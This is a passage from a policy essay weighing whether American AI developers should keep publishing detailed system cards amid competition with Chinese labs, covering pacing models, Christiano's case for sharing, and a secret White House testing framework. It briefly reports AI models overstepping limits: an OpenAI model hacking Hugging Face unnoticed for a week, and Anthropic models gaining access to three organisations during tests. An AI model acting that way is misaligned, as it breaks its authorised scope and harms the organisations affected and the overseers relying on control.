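Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a large lead before its rival can respond, so it has more reason to race ahead. American system cards that give the date of first internal use reduce this problem for Chinese developers, but Anthropic would also need to know what Z.ai was holding back before it could safely pause. In this model, unilateral disclosure is a problem more because the American side learns nothing in return than because the Chinese side learns something.

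*The IAEA Solution*, another strategic model, suggests that a leader can do better by trading information than by giving it away. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them, so both sides would need to know roughly how far apart they are before agreeing to it.

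### What Chinese developers say about their position

On 10 January 2026, leading Chinese developers met in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit that Z.ai organised with Tsinghua University, as ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) records. Asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years, Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered "below 20 percent" and called even that very optimistic, according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Z.ai's Jie Tang warned the gap might be widening.

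Lin's figure matches the threshold in the illustration only by coincidence. He was estimating the chance of overtaking within several years, not the chance that the race was close at the time. Still, his answer suggests that he saw Chinese companies as clear followers. In the simple model, a clear follower becomes more reckless only if it learns that the race is closer than it thought. Three months later, the card for Mythos Preview showed that the race was less close than such a follower would have thought.

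The speakers may not have been entirely frank. They blamed American restrictions on chips, and Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) mentions an analyst who suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy more from Nvidia. However, Tang's warning is more believable because Z.ai had only just sold shares to the public, and a newly listed company has a reason not to tell investors that it is falling behind.

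DeepSeek's own estimate in April, a lag of three to six months, was more precise. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company says it compared itself with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, so it did not need an American safety report to make the estimate. In the illustration's table, DeepSeek was close to one end, where another report changes little.

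Chinese readers with less technical knowledge may hold very different views. In October the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The figure matches Bloomberg Intelligence's, which The Business Times traces to DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on a general benchmark where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a lag of up to nine months, because Chinese laboratories were losing access to rented chips and American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Disclosure should help in this case, because an official who believed the 3% figure would learn from a card like Mythos 5.2's that the race was less close than it looked.

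Yet Chinese reactions to Mythos Preview do not look much like discouragement. Zhou Hongyi of 360 called for a deterrent, which is closer to how a hostile laggard would act than to how a company with nothing to gain would. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai both pursued the dangerous ability and took an extra precaution, a combination that the simple illustration leaves out.

Chinese developers may have few tests to skip. If a company has never tested whether its models can help with biological weapons, news of a close race cannot make it test less. This limits the harm that American cards could have done up to mid-2026. The limit will weaken as DeepSeek carries out its December policy and other companies pay for outside tests, because they will then have tests to cut when they are in a hurry.

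For now, disclosure would prompt a harmful response only if it showed that the Americans were weaker or slower than Chinese developers had supposed. An announced pause is a better example of such news than a system card. When Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next training run, every competitor learned that it had about two extra months. A developer nine months behind would still have been about seven months behind, with little reason to change its plans, but the pause could have halved the gap for a developer four months behind.

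## What American developers would lose by publishing less

If American developers shortened their system cards, Chinese developers would learn less, but so would the governments, security teams, customers, researchers and other American developers who use them. How much these readers would lose depends on whether they act on the information and whether they could get it elsewhere.

### Who uses the information

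Government testing bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI can often examine a model before its release, but most legislators and state officials must rely on what developers publish. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the members cited recent incident disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

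Those disclosures were accident reports, not system cards, but they show how lawmakers use what companies publish. OpenAI had revealed that for about a week it did not know its model had hacked Hugging Face, and the members concluded in their letter that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting". The companies may not have welcomed that conclusion, and the members would have had less evidence for it if OpenAI had kept quiet.

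Security teams need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. A hospital or water company outside Project Glasswing could learn what Mythos Preview was capable of only from the published results. UK AISI measured open models trailing closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a hospital that reads about a new skill in a system card has about that long to replace old software before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

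Disclosed failures have also helped make the case for spending on cyber defence. On 27 August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the letter cited recent testing incidents involving the two companies' models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the appeal, since it sells a service that scans software for flaws.

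It is less clear that customers pay attention. A company building its own agents on Opus 5.5 would want to know that the model refuses fewer malicious requests without Anthropic's extra safeguards. But buyers rushed to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash before Fangcun had finished testing it, which suggests that many do not wait for such information. Hospitals, armed forces and insurers have more reason to wait. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require independent audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, because such buyers need more than a company's word. A system card at least gives them specific claims to check.

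Outside researchers have used the cards to find mistakes and gaps. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's threshold for concern in a weapons trial only because the company had published it, and Mowshowitz could dispute the company's conclusion about research speed for the same reason. If the reports had been confidential, only readers chosen by the company or the government could have raised these objections. Omissions are harder to detect. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

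Other American developers can learn from cards and incident reports just as Chinese ones can. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had gained access to three organisations during tests. OpenAI's experience may have prompted Anthropic to look, though the order of events does not prove it. The largest companies could exchange such warnings privately, but a start-up or a university running agents on its own servers would probably not receive them.

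### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) makes a general argument for publishing capability results. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped start ARC Evals (the testing group that later became METR), argued that publishing evaluation tasks, results and accounts of a model's strengths and weaknesses makes powerful AI less risky, even if it also attracts more investment.

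Christiano's main reason was that people prepare badly for abilities they underestimate. A developer decides how heavily to guard a model based on what a thief could do with it, so a developer that underestimates the model will guard it too lightly. It may also wrongly assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. Christiano expected information about capabilities to drive government policies unless a major accident did so first. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by "tens of percent".

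He accepted that publication has drawbacks. Investors may spend more once they learn how good the models are, and researchers may get ideas from a good test. But he thought the people pushing AI forward fastest would be affected least, because they already work with the models and know what they can do.

He also thought that faster progress now would partly pay for itself by using up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. Suppose that speeding up AI by one day now slows it by *r* days later, and that a day of preparation later is worth *v* times a day now. The net gain, measured in present days, is:

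*rv* − 1

For agents built on language models, Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5. He put *v* at about 2 for technical safety work, so the gain and loss cancel out. He thought *v* was higher for policy work, which would make the acceleration slightly beneficial. He was open to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9. With *v* at 2, the net effect would range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Overall, he made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration.

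Christiano's estimate of *r* now looks too high. He assumed that developers were investing little in agents, so early work would find improvements that a later surge in investment would otherwise have found quickly. Developers now invest heavily in agents, and Christiano wrote that *r* is lower, and can be negative, where investment is already high.

The post does not discuss rival states, and its argument applies to them only in part. Z.ai's engineers work with strong models every day, so they may learn little from a card about a similar one, but they cannot try Mythos and may learn more from its card. Christiano was also concerned with when powerful AI arrives, whereas critics of system cards worry about who is ahead. If a card helps Z.ai gain a month on Anthropic, slower progress across the industry later would not restore Anthropic's lead. If Christiano's guess is right, the harm from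 a shorter American lead would have to be four to nine times the harm from general acceleration to cancel the benefits of sharing. The post does not estimate the harm from a shorter lead.

Some replies to the post also challenged the claim that better language-model agents are good for safety. Christiano expected developers to build agents out of steps that people can follow. One critic instead expected developers to train agents on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would make the agents hard to inspect. Developers have since made heavy use of that kind of training. The critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano replied that the case for sharing did not depend on the claim about agents.

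Another commenter argued that the danger of an evaluation depends on what people would have tried anyway. Testing an agent that hobbyists are about to build adds little risk, but building a better one than anyone had planned may add a lot. By this reasoning, Anthropic's description of its Firefox test did little harm if Chinese laboratories were about to design similar tests, and more if they were not.

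One commenter also worried that developers would compete for the highest score on a test meant to measure danger, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models tested, without naming the model. That could reduce rivalry among American companies, but it would do little to address the concern about China, because a Chinese developer mainly wants to know how good the best American model is.

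### Criticism of imperfect cards

Criticism can discourage developers from publishing even without any change in policy. Critics can attack the specific claims in a system card, but they have much less to work with when a developer publishes nothing. If a careless card attracts more hostility than a missing one, the more open developer has a reason to stop publishing. Some people who want outsiders to examine system cards closely therefore insist that a poor card is better than none.

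The House members' letter named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because they had disclosed incidents. A company that had hidden a similar incident would not have appeared in the letter.

Critics can reduce this problem by mentioning silent competitors too. Suppose a company admits to a risky training mistake but claims that it did no harm. A reviewer can dispute that claim and also name a rival that has not said whether it made the same mistake. The company still has to answer the criticism, but its rival no longer benefits from silence.

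Too much leniency would give companies little reason to write a 200-page card if a three-page one earned as much credit. Companies will also have more reason to mislead as models become more dangerous, because an honest card could provoke a government to intervene. A card that gives false reassurance may be worse than no card, since people who have read nothing at least know that they lack information. Leniency is therefore much easier to justify for incomplete cards than for misleading ones.

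The Future of Life Institute strikes a reasonable balance in grading risk assessment, giving middling marks to the most open companies and much lower ones to those that publish little. DeepSeek's next model card will be a good test of whether other critics do the same. If they criticize a thin summary more harshly than they criticized the lack of results for V3.2, other Chinese developers will have another reason to publish nothing.

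### The White House testing framework

In August 2026 the American government chose not to publish its framework for safety reviews of advanced AI models. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary programme in which companies would give officials access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials then told companies that the government would not publish it.

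Industry representatives saw a draft of the framework and sent back changes. When officials presented the final version to companies on 4 August, they did not let anyone keep, scan or photograph a copy, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The final version had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models.

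Much of the framework's content leaked on the day of the meeting. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it excluded open models and did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. During the review, companies would have to store models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who used them. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the threshold for review were classified, though the framework itself was not. In September, CBS News (2026) reported that there was no requirement to release review results.

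Chinese readers could therefore still learn the outline despite the secrecy, which left many American developers without the official text. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. If so, the government would see fewer models before release, although the programme was meant to let it see more.

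Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, led 28 organisations in asking President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials might need to withhold some parts, but asks to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It argues that secrecy favours the largest companies and leaves Congress to write AI laws without seeing the administration's own rules. It also claims that public discussion would help America keep its lead over China, but gives no evidence for this.

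Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Trahan, quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), wanted a civilian agency to govern AI in a way the public could question. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four federal agencies to obtain the unclassified material. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported further demands for answers.

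The White House has said little about its reasons and did not reply when Semafor asked for them. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argues parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests could contain classified information. Asked about the rest, a spokesperson said: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Neither statement mentions China or explains how publishing the unclassified parts would do harm.

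A columnist at Semafor offered a better justification. He thought the reviews were really meant to give the government a head start on new AI abilities, which could be useful for both cyberattack and defence and which officials would want to keep private anyway. This is his interpretation, not the administration's explanation, and it supports hiding test results more than hiding the testing rules.

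Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar distinction in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He would let officials hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but have them publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging such a model.

The framework illustrates the harms of secrecy better than its benefits. It mainly describes a procedure, and a rival would learn much less about American capability from that than from the results in a system card. A government also owes the public an explanation of how it uses its power, whereas a company that shortens its system card withholds information about its own product.

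### Four policies compared

American developers could keep publishing as they do now, publish only if Chinese developers do, remove the most useful details from their cards, or report only to governments. The last column of the table is a judgement about incentives and is not based on a tested case.

| Policy | What a Chinese developer would stop learning | What the public would lose | Reason for a Chinese developer to start publishing |
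|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unilateral disclosure | Nothing | Nothing | No threat, only the American example and customers' expectations |
| Publish only if Chinese developers do | Results it cannot measure itself, such as Mythos's hacking scores, until Chinese developers publish | The same results, and the chance to check the companies' claims | Some, if it values American cards more than it fears publishing |
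| Withhold the most useful details | Detailed test designs, lists of weaknesses, rates of progress, dates of first internal use | Help in interpreting scores, and early warning that AI is speeding up research | Little, unless American developers offer the details in exchange |
| Report to governments alone | Nearly everything it can learn only from a card | Nearly all detailed results and independent criticism of them | None |

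A threat to stop publishing would persuade a Chinese developer to publish only if the American cards were worth more to it than what it would lose by publishing its own results. Defenders who think the cards reveal little should therefore expect the threat to fail, while critics who think they reveal a great deal should expect it to work better. But those critics also have more reason to want American developers to stop publishing, whatever Chinese developers do.

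Even if Chinese developers value American cards, each might still decide not to publish in return. Suppose the cards are worth 1 to each of five Chinese developers, American developers would keep publishing them if any one of the five published, and that company would lose 3 by doing so. No company would publish alone, because it would lose 3 to gain 1, even though the five together would gain 5. They would need an agreement among themselves or an order from Beijing. If American developers demanded results from all five, a single refusal would end the exchange.

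The threat to publish less would also be hard to believe, because Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from their reputations for openness and California would still require summaries from them. If only Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could still read OpenAI's system cards. DeepSeek might be the easiest to persuade, because its December policy requires it to compare its models with frontier models, and it cannot easily test restricted American ones.

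The public would lose less if developers withheld only selected details, depending on which ones. Anthropic's measures of research speed and its index of progress take up few pages, but they help outsiders judge whether AI is beginning to automate its own development. Detailed test designs and lists of weaknesses are better candidates for removal. Ho and Berg found that readers need some account of a test to interpret its score, but readers may not need enough detail to rebuild the test.

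Developers could also publish some details late. If a Chinese laboratory needs about four months to match an American model, a test design published four months after the model's release would help it much less, and researchers could still check the work. Models with a longer lead would need a longer delay. Delay would not suit warnings about new hacking abilities, which security teams need immediately.

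Independent auditors could see information that developers do not publish. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to others. On 3 December the White House said the six companies in its AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not list publishing the auditors' findings among the milestones.

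Auditing is not yet a full substitute for public scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Until then, auditors will have to take some of a company's claims on trust, and public cards let other people notice what the auditors missed.

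Reporting only to governments would withhold the most information from Chinese developers, including hacking results for models they cannot test themselves. It would also make everyone else depend on officials to act on what they learned and warn the right people. The White House framework gives little reason for confidence in that arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that secrecy would leave researchers, policymakers and American allies guessing about how the reviews worked. Chinese developers already file safety assessments with their regulators and publish little, so they could answer any complaint from Washington by saying that American companies did the same.
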